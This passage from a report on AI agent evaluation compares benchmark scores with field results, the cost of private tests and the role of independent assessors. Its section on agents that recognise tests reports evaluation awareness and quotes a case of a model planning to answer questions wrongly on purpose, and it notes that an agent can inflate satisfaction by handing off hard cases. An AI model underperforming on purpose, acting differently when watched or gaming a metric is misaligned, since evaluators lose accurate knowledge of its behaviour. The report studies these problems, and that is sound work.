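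The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after adjustment for this strictness, the models' approval rate averaged about 24 percentage points below their test score. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

Unlike human programmers, who normally can, the models couldn't respond to the reviews. The result is strong evidence that passing the tests doesn't make a change acceptable, but weak evidence about what an agent could achieve with feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for one change may reject other valid solutions.

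### Comparing scores with field results

The most encouraging evidence comes from tests that a company built for its own agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes support agents at Nubank, a financial company. For an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, the team defined five checks, such as whether the agent had resolved the problem. Three specialists labelled 90 to 888 examples for each check, and the team used the labels to improve its model judges. It then tried ten versions of the agent on real customers, starting each at 1% of traffic.

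Customers were generally more satisfied with versions that failed fewer checks. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and added 37 points to the transactional net promoter score, which comes from a survey after each support conversation. Version 6 barely improved on either measure.

However, the team used the test scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those versions. The relationship between failures and satisfaction also varied by type of request. In debt management, failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. In credit-limit support, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by 4.5. A local test may therefore show which version is better without showing how much customers will benefit.

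GitHub Copilot's developers found much weaker evidence that their tests predict field results. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five internal benchmarks with live experiments on 20 candidate models for suggesting edits while a programmer types. None of the reported correlations was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. But each correlation used at most ten experiments, and with ten, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant even without that correction. The benchmarks may have some predictive value that so few experiments couldn't detect.

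The same project shows how much the surrounding product can matter. With the model unchanged, the developers stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, and users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions. A test of the model alone would have missed this improvement.

A company with enough past field experiments can use them to calibrate its test scores. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) applies this method to predict whether changes to a conversational AI system would increase user engagement. On a separate group of experiments, the calibrated score had an F1 of 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the raw score. Calibration also reduced the number of predictions in the wrong direction from 31 to zero. Engagement is a poor goal for customer service, though, since a customer with an unsolved problem may keep talking.

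Benchmark authors without field data can still check whether their rankings hold on unseen tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes basing rankings on this check instead of on average scores. The check is weaker than a field trial because the unseen tasks may have the same simulated users and tidy data as the original tasks.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can distinguish a test from real work may behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. A model may also hide an ability. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 planned to answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

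Models can often tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that frontier models sorted transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained on six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe for each model would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that they act differently as a result.

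Clues that an agent is being tested matter more if they would not appear in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment. An unusual request might make an agent suspect a test, but it would arouse the same suspicion in real use, so the test would still be representative. A database with only 20 passengers is a clue that exists only in the test, so the test's author should remove it.

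The agent's instructions may also affect how often it recognises a test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character designed to be wary of exploitation remarked most often that it was being tested. Each character answered each question once, in one long conversation, so this result is only suggestive. It is still a reason to test the complete product instead of relying on results for its model.

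An A2A assessor can't see the assessee's reasoning, so it can't count how often the assessee suspects a test. The airline could instead compare the assessee's behaviour on similar requests in the test and in a live trial. If the assessee asks for consent before 99% of charges in the test but only 90% in the trial, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, whatever the cause of the difference.

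### Which decisions a score can inform

Public scores are most useful for making a shortlist. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that rankings are easier to defend than absolute scores, partly because a benchmark's tasks aren't a representative sample of real work. A buyer can use a leaderboard to narrow 20 agents to four, but an agent that passed 60% of the benchmark's tasks won't necessarily handle 60% of the buyer's own requests.

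A developer can use a fixed test to check whether a new version has become worse, then try the new version on a small share of customers. *CARE* (2026) describes a live comparison in which the old and new versions serve customers during the same period, so a busy week affects both. The main measure is customer satisfaction, but the developers also track how often the agent hands a conversation to staff. Both measures are needed because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing over the difficult cases.

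Scores are least informative about rare, serious errors. If an agent makes no wrongful charges in 200 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, an airline that handles 100,000 booking changes a year would face 1,500 wrongful charges. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without an error. The airline would do better to limit the damage, for example by capping charges or requiring staff to approve large ones.

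### When a private assessment is worth its cost

A private assessment pays for itself if it is likely enough to change a decision that matters:

expected saving = chance of changing the choice × failures avoided × cost per failure

Suppose a private test costs $20,000 and has a 20% chance of leading the airline to an agent that fails five percentage points less often. With 100,000 booking changes a year, that agent would avoid 5,000 failures. If each failure costs $30 in staff time, the expected saving is 0.2 × 5,000 × $30 = $30,000, so the test is worth buying. An airline with 10,000 changes a year would expect to save only $3,000, so it should probably rely on public results and a cautious trial, unless the agent could cause serious harm.

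The calculation covers only one year and one choice. The airline could use the same tasks to check later versions, which would spread the cost.

### When to use an independent assessor

A buyer can often run its own tests on an agent, since it will suffer much of the harm from a bad choice. An independent assessor is more important when the people at risk can't test the agent, as with passengers whose cards it can charge or citizens whose benefits it helps decide. A buyer also needs an independent assessor when its decision depends on a vendor's score that it can't check.

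Independence reduces conflicts of interest but doesn't make a test valid. An independent assessor that ran τ-bench unchanged would have used the same 25 faulty airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organisations deploying agents know best which failures matter, so an assessor should consult them when choosing what to test. A public body should also consult the people the agent will affect, because an airline may care less about some failures than its passengers do.

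Tabassi and colleagues warn that if benchmarks don't reliably predict behaviour in use, finding evidence to certify agents remains an open problem. A public body should therefore not approve an agent on a benchmark score alone. It could also require a monitored trial in the intended setting and reports of serious failures afterwards. This work needs funding, and Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain independent assessors.

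### Public benchmarks and local tests

Public benchmarks let buyers compare many vendors on the same tasks and share the cost of building those tasks. They also let outsiders find errors. After Kirgis and colleagues analyzed τ-bench, they learned that another team had already found many of the same errors. Outsiders can't inspect a private test, so similar errors in one could mislead its owner for years.

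Local tests can reflect a company's own policies, customers and costs, and vendors can't easily tune their agents to tasks they haven't seen. Nubank's experience suggests that a few hundred good labels can be enough for a useful check. But outsiders can't inspect a private test, and the people who write it may include only the problems they already know about.

A buyer can use a public benchmark to choose a shortlist and a local test to choose among the finalists. For the local test, Zhou and colleagues advise comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

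AAA could reduce the work this takes. The airline could write one private assessor and invite every shortlisted vendor to connect its agent through A2A, without having to rebuild the agent. The scores would be based on the airline's own requests and policies, so they would be better evidence of how each agent would perform there than its rank on a public leaderboard.
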